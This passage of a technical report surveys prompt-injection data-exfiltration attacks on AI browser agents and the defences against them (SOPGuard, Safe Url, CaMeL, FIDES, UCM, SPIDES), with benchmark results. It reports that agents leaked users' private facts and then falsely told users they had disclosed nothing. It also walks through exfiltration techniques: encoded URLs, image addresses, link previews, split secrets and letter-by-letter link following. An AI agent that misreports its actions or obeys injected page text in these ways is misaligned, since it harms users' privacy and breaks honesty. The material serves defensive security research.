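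Wang and colleagues anticipated this problem, so SOPGuard asks the user to approve the transfer instead of blocking it. Users may also have to approve fewer transfers than the speaker example suggests, since SOPGuard averaged only 0.22 approvals per completed task across Zverev and colleagues' whole benchmark. But a warning about a product name looks much like a warning about a password, because SOPGuard's labels record where text came from but not whether it is private.

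### Facts that cross without any text

SOPGuard compares origins when the agent writes text, but an agent can also reveal private data by what it clicks. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union and later to register them for a community event. The event's website offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without one. If the agent chooses the union, that choice reveals the user's membership to the website, even though the agent typed nothing about it.

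Shahriar and colleagues tested 20 kinds of private fact with six models. The websites contained no malicious instructions, the user had told the agent not to reveal personal details, and a general option was always available. The researchers varied which option matched the secret, so that a preference unrelated to the secret would not look like a leak. Agents that had learned the fact still chose the option that revealed it in 61.1% of sessions. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent wrongly told the user in its final answer that it had disclosed nothing.

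A click can also give an attacker access without moving any private text. In Hossen's experiment with the access review, the injected note was on one origin and the approval button on another, so a check on written text would have had nothing to compare.

Despite these gaps, a check like SOPGuard's suits the thefts that Trail of Bits demonstrated on Comet. All five exploits sent text from Gmail to a server on another origin, so a mismatch in labels could have triggered a warning each time. But the check would have to cover the addresses the agent opens as well as the text it types into pages, because the fragments exploit sent the stolen email in a web address.

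## How data leaves in web requests, and how requests can be restricted

The fragments exploit could send an email in a web address because a browser has to tell a server which page it wants. Suppose a user has mentioned to an assistant that their dog's name is Biscuit, and the assistant then opens this made-up address:

`notes.example/page?pet=Biscuit`

The browser sends the part of the address after the host name to the server at notes.example. Whoever runs the server can then find the dog's name in the request log, even if the server returned only an error message. HTTPS hides this part of the address from others on the network, but not from the server.

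OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that software often makes such requests in the background, for instance to load an image or preview a link. The user may therefore see no sign that data has left.

### Addresses, forms, images and previews

The simplest way to send data out is to have the browser open a web address that contains it. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* reproduces the text Brave used against the Fellou browser. The text contained instructions for the agent to read the title of the user's latest email in Gmail and then open an address on another site that ended with that title.

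An agent can also enter the data in a form. Form entries are often sent in the body of the request instead of the address, so a check that reads only addresses will miss them. Models also tend to fill in a field when some text describes it as required. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five DeepSeek and Claude configurations a fictional customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to prepare a product offer. A memo falsely claimed that the offer had to include these details.

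In 90 sessions, the prompt also contained a policy restricting the use of the details, and the models broke it in 40 of them. Under the strictest policy, they still disclosed something in 8 of 30 sessions. The researchers recorded what the models wrote but sent nothing over a network, so the test covers disclosure by the models but not transmission to an attacker.

Images can leak data when a program displays a message. Many chat panels and email programs show formatted text, in which an image is written as an address that the program loads. If an attacker gets the model to write an image address that contains private data, the program sends the data to the server at that address as soon as it shows the message. The agent doesn't need a browsing tool for this.

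Link previews can leak data in a similar way. Slack, Telegram and other messaging apps fetch each linked page to show its title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that an agent can leak data by posting a link, even if nobody clicks it. The agent OpenClaw was exposed in its default Telegram setup, though its users can turn previews off. Apps that post to Slack can also opt out of previews (Willison, 2024). The messaging service usually fetches the page from its own servers, so a control inside the user's browser would not detect the request.

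### Silent requests and split secrets

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such requests happen by monitoring network traffic instead of the agent's answers. The eBay researchers built an assistant on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Whenever the user mentioned a link, the software fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the model's context, which already contained a fictional secret.

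In every run, the user asked only for a summary. The attacker instructed the agent to make a web request containing the secret, supposedly to verify its connection. The researchers placed this instruction in the page's title, its description (metadata that visitors don't normally see), its body or the text of a link. They also varied whether the link led directly to the page or through redirects, and whether the agent had to send the secret whole or in four pieces.

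The tests covered 16 combinations, with 30 runs each. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user looked normal, so a safety test that examined only the answers would have missed them.

Splitting the secret made each request look less suspicious. A four-character piece can pass for ordinary technical data, and a filter searching for the whole secret won't find it. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 96.7% of runs when the agent sent the secret whole, and in 26.3% when it sent the secret in pieces.

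That figure doesn't mean that attackers obtained 73% less. The agent still contacted their server in about 77% of the runs with a split secret, compared with 99% of the others. Lan and colleagues don't report how often all four pieces arrived, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from stealth and how much from failed attacks. They also report that only 15.8% of the split runs leaked data within the first three requests, which is impossible under their definition if 26.3% leaked it in the first. The size of the effect is uncertain.

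The researchers then tested several defences, again with 30 runs each, against the version of the attack that put the instruction in the page body and sent the secret whole.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| System message telling the model to treat web content as data | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 56.7% |
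| List of permitted domains | 0% |
| Block on suspicious domains and paths | 0% |

The first three defences work only if the model follows the warning. The software applies the list of permitted domains later, when it is about to send the request. With the list in place, the model still attempted the theft in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every attempt.

The test was easy for the network controls, because the list contained only four domains and the attacker's was obviously not one of them. The paper calls the last defence "redirect detection", but it looks for bare numeric addresses, certain domain endings and words such as "steal" in the path, which an attacker could avoid with a less conspicuous address. The setup favoured the attack by using a small model, a minimal system message and a secret already in the context, so the 88.1% is not an estimate for commercial browsers.

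### Permitted sites that pass data on

An allowlist, or list of permitted domains, is harder to keep safe in a real product. Many products apply one to images through a content security policy, which a website sends to the browser to limit where its pages may load content from. An attacker can bypass an allowlist by finding a permitted site that will store or forward data. Willison records several such cases, including one that the security firm PromptArmor describes in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

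| Product | Permitted site | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered the domain and read its logs |
| Google Antigravity, 2025 | A service for logging web requests | Anyone could create a log there and read it |
| Superhuman, 2026 | Google's domain for documents | A Google Form stored data from an image address |
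| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Anthropic's own programming interface | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's Anthropic account |

Redirects can also get a request past a check on its destination. Bing's search results use links that start on bing.com and forward the visitor to another site. Tenable (2025) found that an earlier ChatGPT check accepted these links as safe, so ChatGPT loaded images through them from sites the check might otherwise have rejected.

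In a later attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Bing itself contacted the attacker's server. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how a link to a genuine Microsoft page carried a prompt in its query string. When the user clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox and began writing an answer that included an image address containing an email's title. Microsoft's software made such image code harmless only once the answer was complete, but the browser loaded the image while the answer was still appearing.

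The page's security policy would have blocked an image from the attacker's site, so the image address pointed to Bing's image search, which fetches a picture when given its address. Bing's server then requested the attacker's address, which contained the email title. The policy in the user's browser did not apply to Bing's request. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

### OpenAI's index of public addresses

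OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted domains. First, trusted sites may redirect to untrusted ones. Second, people visit far more sites than any list would cover, and frequent warnings would teach them to click through without thinking.

An earlier rule kept ChatGPT from adding private data to the web addresses it received by barring it from changing them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule. The attacker supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT sent out the data one character at a time by opening the matching addresses in order. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Radware reported the problem in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

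In January 2026, OpenAI explained its newer check, which asks whether an exact address was already public:

1. A crawler collects addresses from the public web, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent may load it.
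4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

The crawler might have found notes.example/page, but it would be unlikely to have found the version with Biscuit's name added. In that case, the agent could load only the first address. The check does not require judging whether the site is reputable or whether "Biscuit" is private.

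OpenAI guarantees only that an agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself. A page at a public address may still contain lies or forged commands.

OpenAI calls this mechanism Safe Url and applied it to navigation and bookmarks in Atlas. If Atlas's agent was about to send a third party information from the conversation, the browser either showed the information to the user and asked for confirmation, or blocked the request and prompted the agent to try another way. A check on addresses does not cover what an agent types into a comment or message on an approved page. In Zenity's attack on Atlas, for example, the agent sent phishing messages through WhatsApp's ordinary website.

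The index also works better for reading public pages than for working in private accounts. The address of one user's order or email thread shouldn't appear in a public index, so a browser must either warn about such pages or make exceptions for them. OpenAI's two posts don't explain how Atlas handled this or how often its users saw warnings.

### What public addresses can still reveal

In 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that data could be stolen through image addresses. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. In its paper, OpenAI acknowledges the main gap, which is that an agent can still reveal information by choosing among addresses that are all in the index.

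If a site has one public page about cats and another about dogs, an attacker could tell the agent to open the page that matches the user's pet. With *N* indexed pages to choose from, each visit can reveal up to log₂ *N* bits. A choice among 32 pages can reveal five bits, so four visits could in principle convey a six-digit login code, which contains about 20 bits. Long documents would take far more visits.

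Rehberger notes that such requests may arrive out of order, and that a browser may answer a repeated request from its cache without contacting the site. He suggests making the attack harder by caching responses for a few minutes or refusing to open the same address twice in one session. He warns that OpenAI's developers may forget to apply the check in some products, as happened with an earlier version that was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. As he understands it, ChatGPT also treats any address in the user's message as safe for the rest of that chat.

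In July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul used the same kind of gap in a successful attack on Claude's chat assistant. Anthropic had restricted the assistant's page-fetching tool to exact addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. Paul built a site whose pages linked to further pages letter by letter. A notice claimed that AI assistants had to identify themselves by finding their user's profile, and Claude spelled out the answer by following the links.

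Willison reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links found in fetched pages, so it also can't follow a useful link in an article. OpenAI's rule would have required the attacker to get all the pages indexed first.

### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT users can also give up live web access by using Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT then reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and restricts images in answers.

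Willison (2026) approves of the design because fixed rules enforce it, rather than an AI model that an attacker might mislead. He infers from the need for such a mode that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly stop a determined attacker. OpenAI intends the mode for people and organisations with sensitive data, not for most users.

Lockdown Mode switches the agent off, so it can't protect someone who needs an agent to book a flight. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the mode also doesn't affect memory, file uploads, or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. In workspaces that an organisation manages, connected apps can stay available, and OpenAI advises administrators not to enable actions whose results an attacker might see.

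With the mode on, forged commands can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort its answer. Users can also turn the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents all data theft, since enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features could still let data out.

### Inspecting what goes out

Another option is to let the agent contact any site but search each outgoing request for private data. Such a filter can check form entries and messages as well as web addresses, but it has to recognise the data in whatever form the agent sends it.

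In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this with a fictional access token that the agent was allowed to send to only one trusted host. GPT-4o leaked nothing in response to ten openly worded types of attack. But it leaked the token in all 20 trials when the page called it a signature for checking data, and in all 20 when the page called it a configuration value. ChatGPT itself resisted similar pages in all 48 valid trials, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

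The researchers then added a filter that blocked the exact token, and tested it with instructions in the attacker's page to send the token in various encodings. The leak rate fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%. A better filter, which could decode the five encodings in the test, reduced it to zero. The researchers next tried encodings that filter had not been built for. The token leaked in every trial with one of these, ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet.

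A list of permitted hosts stopped all these attacks because it restricted where requests could go, regardless of their content. This result follows from defining a leak as sending the token to a host not on the list, so it doesn't show how often a real product could work with so short a list. The agent also took only one action per trial, so the experiment did not test secrets split across several requests. Most of the models were small, and all were older than those in current browsers.

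Lan and colleagues got better results with two content filters, one for words such as "password" and one for random-looking strings. No data reached the attacker with either filter. But the agent tried to send the secret in 100% of runs without a defence, 23.3% with the first filter and none with the second. A filter that acts after the model has written a request shouldn't affect how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values because of the monitoring, but they don't explain how it could have known about it. These results are therefore weak evidence that the filters work.

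| Control | What it stops | What can get past it | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of domains | Any request to an unlisted site, even with encoded data | Data that a listed site stores or forwards | The agent can't use most of the web |
| Index of public addresses | New addresses with private data added | Choices among public pages; text in forms and messages | Warnings on new or personal pages |
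| Inspection of content | Data the filter recognises, in addresses, forms and messages | Encoded, reworded or split data | Blocks when the user wants to send the same data |

An allowlist suits an agent that does one job on a few sites, such as filing expenses in a company's own system. For an agent that reads widely, the index burdens the user less and gives stronger protection than a search for secrets. The index doesn't cover forms, so a browser that fills them in needs another check before it submits them. Content inspection can catch careless leaks in forms, but a shop legitimately needs the customer's address, and that address alone doesn't show whether the recipient is a shop or a thief.

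### An exit outside the agent

These controls can also miss a leak if another program makes the request. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed this in May 2026 with Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a user's Microsoft email, files and Teams messages. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks for permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that the agent didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and that users couldn't change this setting.

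The exception for messages to oneself can still expose data, because Teams and Outlook load outside images when the user opens a message. Copilot Cowork could also create download links that work for anyone who has them.

In the demonstration, the user had installed a skill, a file of reusable instructions for the agent, in which five of the 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, those lines told the agent that a service could create previews of the documents. The agent collected download links for the user's recent files, put them into image addresses and sent these to the user in a Teams message. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker, who could then download the files.

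The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly than the default setting and exposed more files. The activity log showed that the agent had sent a message but not the message's contents.

Checking the addresses the agent opened would not have caught this, because the agent never opened the attacker's address. To prevent it, either Teams would have to stop loading outside images in messages written by an agent, or Copilot Cowork would have to ask before sending those messages. Administrators can block downloads of sensitive files, but employees then can't print those files or open them in Word or Excel.

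PromptArmor later found another way for data to leave Copilot Cowork. The product runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no access to untrusted sites. A separate service outside the sandbox copied files in and out, and it accepted web addresses as the source. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* explains that malicious code in a skill could give this service any address, to fetch new commands and to send out the results. The code could keep running in the background after the user pressed stop. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with it.

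## Tracking trusted and secret data through the agent

A check on an outgoing request can examine its address and contents, but cannot detect whether a stranger's text led the agent to make it. Several research groups have therefore built agents in which ordinary software records where each piece of data came from and who may read it. This software decides which actions to allow, so the protection should hold even if an attacker has completely deceived the model.

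### One model plans and another reads

The simplest of these designs uses two language models. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a privileged model that has tools but never reads outside text, and a quarantined model that reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a request to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text as a variable, VAR1. The privileged model receives only the variable's name. It requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. The privileged model then requests that the controller show VAR2 to the user. If the email contains a forged command to forward the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model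 can't forward anything.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to deceive the user directly, for instance by persuading them to paste private data into a website.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains another weakness, which researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then carries out exactly the steps it planned, but the document goes to the attacker. In this attack, called false-data injection, the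 attacker supplies a wrong value instead of a new instruction.

### CaMeL and FIDES

DeepMind's own system, CaMeL, addresses this weakness by tracking each value. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside text, and a special interpreter runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. In Bob's case, the notes are an untrusted source, so an address taken from them is untrusted too. A policy can let the program send email to known addresses but require the user's approval for any other address.

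Someone has to write and maintain those policies, and the interpreter must never lose a tag. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. False-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the ordinary agent, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone, and 23.1% with its normal policies added. The policies added little protection because CaMeL's code dropped the tag whenever the quarantined model extracted a value. This is a fault in the code rather than the design, but attackers can still exploit it. False data was far more effective than injected instructions, which succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases in the same tests, even without CaMeL.

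FIDES, from Microsoft, applies the same idea to an agent that plans one step at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, which labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it, then blocks actions that would violate those labels. When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary.

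FIDES hides a tool result behind a variable only if showing it would make the context's label stricter. The planning model can then query the quarantined model about the hidden text and restrict the answer to a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain a forged command.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. After the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against FIDES. With the policies switched off, 21 succeeded because the planning model could still open untrusted variables. The protection lowered the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed in AgentDojo's four settings from between 70.0% and 98.8% to between 41.0% and 59.0%. FIDES did better with a stronger reasoning model.

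### Why browsers are harder to protect

CaMeL and FIDES rely on each tool always doing the same thing and on each result having a known source. A "send email" tool always sends an email, but a click in a browser may open a photograph or delete an account, depending on what is under the pointer. A page can also mix data from several sources under the same origin, such as a shop's prices, a stranger's review and the user's saved card.

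*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its plan must cover everything the agent might find there, such as a login page or a cookie notice. At each branch, a quarantined model checks whether a condition holds on the screen. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks, the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

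An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that attacks of this kind succeeded in 87.8% of 74 tests against the adapted CaMeL, almost as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). Before the agent reads any page, their system, COBRA, decides which sites, operations and values each branch may use. It blocked every attack and kept 97% of the agent's performance on harmless tasks.

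### Checking the request behind a click

COBRA uses a modified version of an earlier system, ceLLMate, to enforce its limits on web requests instead of clicks. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a click has no fixed meaning, but the request it causes usually does. For example, one request on GitLab, a site for sharing code, always adds a login key to the user's account.

In ceLLMate, a website's owner publishes an "agent sitemap" that lists such requests and what each one does. Before the task starts, a language model reads only the user's instruction and chooses the necessary permissions from a prepared list, such as permission to place an order of up to $50. The user confirms the choice, and the software blocks any request that the permissions don't cover. Three leading models chose the right permissions in at least 94% of tasks.

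To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that carried out 12 attacks on GitLab directly, as if the attacker already controlled the agent. The user's task required only reading and writing issues (GitLab's discussion threads), and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. But ceLLMate doesn't record what influenced a request, so an agent that may comment on an issue can still be tricked into putting a secret in the comment. A limit of $50 per order also allows two orders of $49 each, so ceLLMate can also limit how often the agent uses a permission.

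### Hiding what strangers wrote

Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) hides the parts of a page that strangers could have written from the agent. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) ask site owners to mark those parts, and the software replaces each one with a placeholder such as "review 3". The agent can ask a quarantined model about a placeholder, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or one of at most ten options, none of which can hold a forged command.

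On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, agents with UCM couldn't complete tasks that depended on free text, such as finding a contributor's name, unless the user checked and approved the text. Strengthened attacks on an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 17% of the time without a defence and never with UCM.

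An attacker can still use false data to cause a wrong answer of the right type. Suppose the user asks the agent to add stefan01 to a private project. Usernames are untrusted text, so the agent sees only placeholders in the search results and asks the quarantined model about each one, "Is this username stefan01?" An attacker could register a similar name that makes the quarantined model answer yes, and the agent would then give the attacker access. Nikolić and colleagues found this case by assuming an attacker who could choose every answer, so they haven't shown that a short username could cause the wrong answer. The attacker would also have to predict the user's request.

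UCM limits the damage a false review can do when an agent combines many opinions. It sends each review to the quarantined model separately, so a false one can't change the verdict on the others.

### How SPIDES labels a page

UCM tracks only whether text is trustworthy, so it has no rule about where private data may go. Zverev and colleagues added such a rule in SPIDES, published in October 2026. It gives every page element two labels. The integrity label, *I*, is either Trusted or Untrusted. The reader label, *R*, lists who may read the element, which can include the user and any number of origins. If *R* is Public, the user and every origin may read it.

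SPIDES accepts labels only from sites on the user's list of trusted origins, which should include every site where the user has an account. The owners of these sites add the labels to the HTML. An element without a label takes the label of the nearest labelled element around it, or counts as Trusted and Public if there is none. Everything from any other site counts as Untrusted and Public.

The agent's context has a label as well, made up of *I_ctx* and *R_ctx*. It starts as Trusted and Public. SPIDES replaces a piece of the page with a variable if showing it would make the context's label stricter, which happens when

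(*I_ctx* = Trusted and *I* = Untrusted) or *R_ctx* ⊈ *R*.

The second condition means that someone on the context's reader list isn't allowed to read the new piece.

The agent can pass variables to a quarantined model, whose answer becomes another variable, or put them into a form without reading them. If it needs to know what a variable contains, it can ask SPIDES to reveal it. SPIDES then updates the context's label as follows:

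- *I_ctx* becomes Untrusted if the revealed piece is Untrusted.
- *R_ctx* becomes *R_ctx* ∩ *R*, the readers that appear on both lists.

The context's label can therefore become stricter during a task but never looser.

Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a shop page that shows a pair of earbuds for £79, a customer review and the user's saved card. The price is Trusted and Public, so the agent sees it immediately. The review, which contains a command to email an outside address, is Untrusted, so the agent sees only a variable in its place. The card is Trusted, but only the user and the shop may read it. The context is still Public at this point, so SPIDES hides the card too.

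If the agent reveals the card but not the review, the context stays Trusted, and only the user and the shop may read it. If the agent then reveals the review, the context becomes Untrusted, but the permitted readers stay the same because anyone may read the review.

### The two policies

Before the agent acts, SPIDES compares these labels with two policies. The trusted-action policy, *P_T*, stops untrusted text from influencing an action. It holds if

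*I_ctx* = Trusted and every value in the action is Trusted.

The permitted-flow policy, *P_F*, stops private data from reaching an origin that may not read it. For an action on an element from origin *o*, it holds if

*o* ∈ *R_arg* ∩ *R_ctx*,

where *R_arg* is the set of readers allowed by every variable in the action. The formula includes *R_ctx* because the agent might write down or act on anything it has already read.

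Which policy applies depends on what the action could do:

| Action | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reading the current page | None |
| Filling in a field without submitting it, on any site | *P_T* or *P_F* |
| Clicking, submitting or navigating on a site that isn't on the trusted list | *P_T* or *P_F* |
| Clicking, submitting or navigating on a trusted site | *P_T* |
| Running code | Always blocked |

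SPIDES asks the user to approve any other action that doesn't meet its requirement. The rule is stricter on trusted sites because the user may be logged in there, so any click could spend money or change an account.

Now suppose the agent tries to enter the card number on a site other than the shop. The outcome follows from the policies:

| Revealed so far | Context's integrity | Context's readers | Entering the card on another site |
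|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Trusted | Public | Allowed, with the card as a variable |
| Card | Trusted | User and shop | Allowed |
| Review | Untrusted | Public | Needs approval |
| Card and review | Untrusted | User and shop | Needs approval |

Once the agent has read the review, *P_T* fails because the review may have influenced the decision. *P_F* fails because the other site isn't one of the card's permitted readers. Keeping the card in a variable doesn't help, because the variable keeps the card's reader label.

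Before the agent has read the review, *P_F* still fails, but *P_T* holds, and that alone is enough to allow the transfer without approval. The agent has read only the user's request and trusted text, so no attacker can have prompted the transfer. The user may well have asked the agent to pay at another shop with the same card. Requiring approval here would interrupt many legitimate tasks without stopping an injection. The drawback is that SPIDES won't warn the user if the model mistakenly enters the card on the wrong site.

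The same rules would have interrupted the fake CAPTCHA exploit against Comet if Gmail was on the user's list and had suitable labels. The attacker's page would be Untrusted, so a quarantined model could summarise it without showing the forged notice to the agent's main model. If the agent revealed the notice anyway, SPIDES would let it open the attacker's next address, because the context would contain nothing private. SPIDES would also allow the redirect to Gmail, because it checks only the address the agent requested. But when the agent tried to submit the user's email to the attacker, the action would fail both policy checks, and SPIDES would prompt the user.

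### Results on MicroNet

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 imitation websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. MicroNet has 56 attacks and 56 legitimate tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. Half of the attacks try to leak private data, and the other half try to make the agent take an unauthorised action, such as a purchase. The attacker's text appears on the attacker's own sites, in posts on trusted sites, and in frames like those used for advertisements.

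The researchers tested each of five models five times: the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. They assumed an adversary who controls the output of any model that has read untrusted text. In 50 of the attacks, the attacker's text contained instructions. Whenever that text reached the agent's main model, the test software replaced the model's answer with the actions the attacker wanted, so a model's own resistance to injection couldn't improve the results.

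The other six attacks used false data. Because the researchers couldn't predict the agent's questions, they had the models generate the attacker's answers instead of preparing them in advance. The false-data results therefore come from a weaker adversary than the one the researchers describe.

The table shows the range of attack success rates across the five models. The overall rates without a defence are calculated from the other two columns.

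| Defence | All attacks | Injected instructions | False data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.0–97.6% | 40.0–80.0% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 54.8–77.2% | 30.0–50.0% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 0% | 43.3–63.3% |
| UCM+ | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SOPGuard, which asks for approval when text moves between origins, missed attacks within one site and harmful clicks that carried no text. Roughly half of the attacks that used false data succeeded against UCM, and its overall attack success rate is low only because six of the 56 attacks were of this kind. UCM's quarantined model gives a typed answer straight to the agent, which acts on it without further checks.

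UCM+ is a variant that Zverev and colleagues made for a fairer comparison. Its quarantined model can write free text, but the agent receives every answer as a variable it can never open. UCM+ also blocked every attack, so the MicroNet results are no evidence that SPIDES is safer. But UCM+ has no rule about where a variable may go, and the researchers had to add approvals to give it the same guarantees as SPIDES.

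SPIDES did have an advantage over UCM+ on legitimate tasks that require the agent to read something before it can choose the right action. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed 92.0% of these tasks and UCM+ completed 69.3%, because an agent with UCM+ can't look inside its variables.

SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the 56 tasks, depending on the model. The next table compares it with UCM and with no defence. The figures are averages of the results for two kinds of task.

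| Model | No defence | SPIDES | UCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | 48.9% |

SPIDES improved the result for Claude Opus 5.5. The provider's safety filters sometimes blocked answers when the context contained passwords or phishing messages, and they blocked fewer answers when SPIDES hid that material from the main model. With the two GPT models and Claude Sonnet 5, SPIDES lowered the result by 5 to 11 percentage points. It also roughly doubled the price of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

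SPIDES also did better on the two cases that SOPGuard got wrong. When the agent checked a speaker's price on a second site, SPIDES asked for no approval in 21 of 25 runs. In the other case, it blocked all 25 attempts to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. It let the agent type the address into the profile, because both were on the same origin, but saving the profile required a click that *P_T* did not allow.

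### When the labels are wrong

The guarantee holds only if site owners label their pages correctly, and SPIDES's defaults for unlabeled content are permissive. If an owner adds a comment section to a trusted site and forgets to label it, SPIDES assigns the comments the same trust level as the site. It also treats a saved card as public if the owner forgets to label it. Zverev and colleagues wrote MicroNet's labels themselves, so their results don't show how often real owners would make such mistakes.

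Labelling a site may take only modest work. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand, and needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the untrusted content. Labelling who may read the content as well would take more work, and the owner also has to update the labels as the site changes.

A language model can do some of the labelling. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the structure of a page with all its text removed, so that an attacker's words couldn't influence the labels. By their counts, it missed none of the types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10.5% on GitLab. It also marked some trusted elements as untrusted, which is safer than the reverse but makes the agent less useful.

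A single untrusted element mislabelled as trusted can be enough for an attack to succeed. In a test of UCM on GitLab, the researchers deliberately labelled the issue description, which contained the attacker's text, as trusted. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, still below the 17% for an agent without a defence. But once the model can see the text, its own judgement is the only remaining defence, and an attacker could use stronger attacks than those in this test.

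The user's list of trusted sites can also be wrong. If the user leaves out their bank, SPIDES treats the account balance as public and applies the weaker rule to clicks on the bank's pages. If the user adds a malicious site, its owner can label forged commands as Trusted. An attacker who can run code on a legitimate site could also change its labels, and SPIDES relies on the site's ordinary defences to prevent this.

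### Gaps that correct labels leave open

A correct reader label may still be too broad, because it lists websites rather than people. On a messaging site, it can't limit a message to one contact, so the agent is allowed to type a private message into any other conversation on the same site. The agent would normally need approval to press send if it had read untrusted text.

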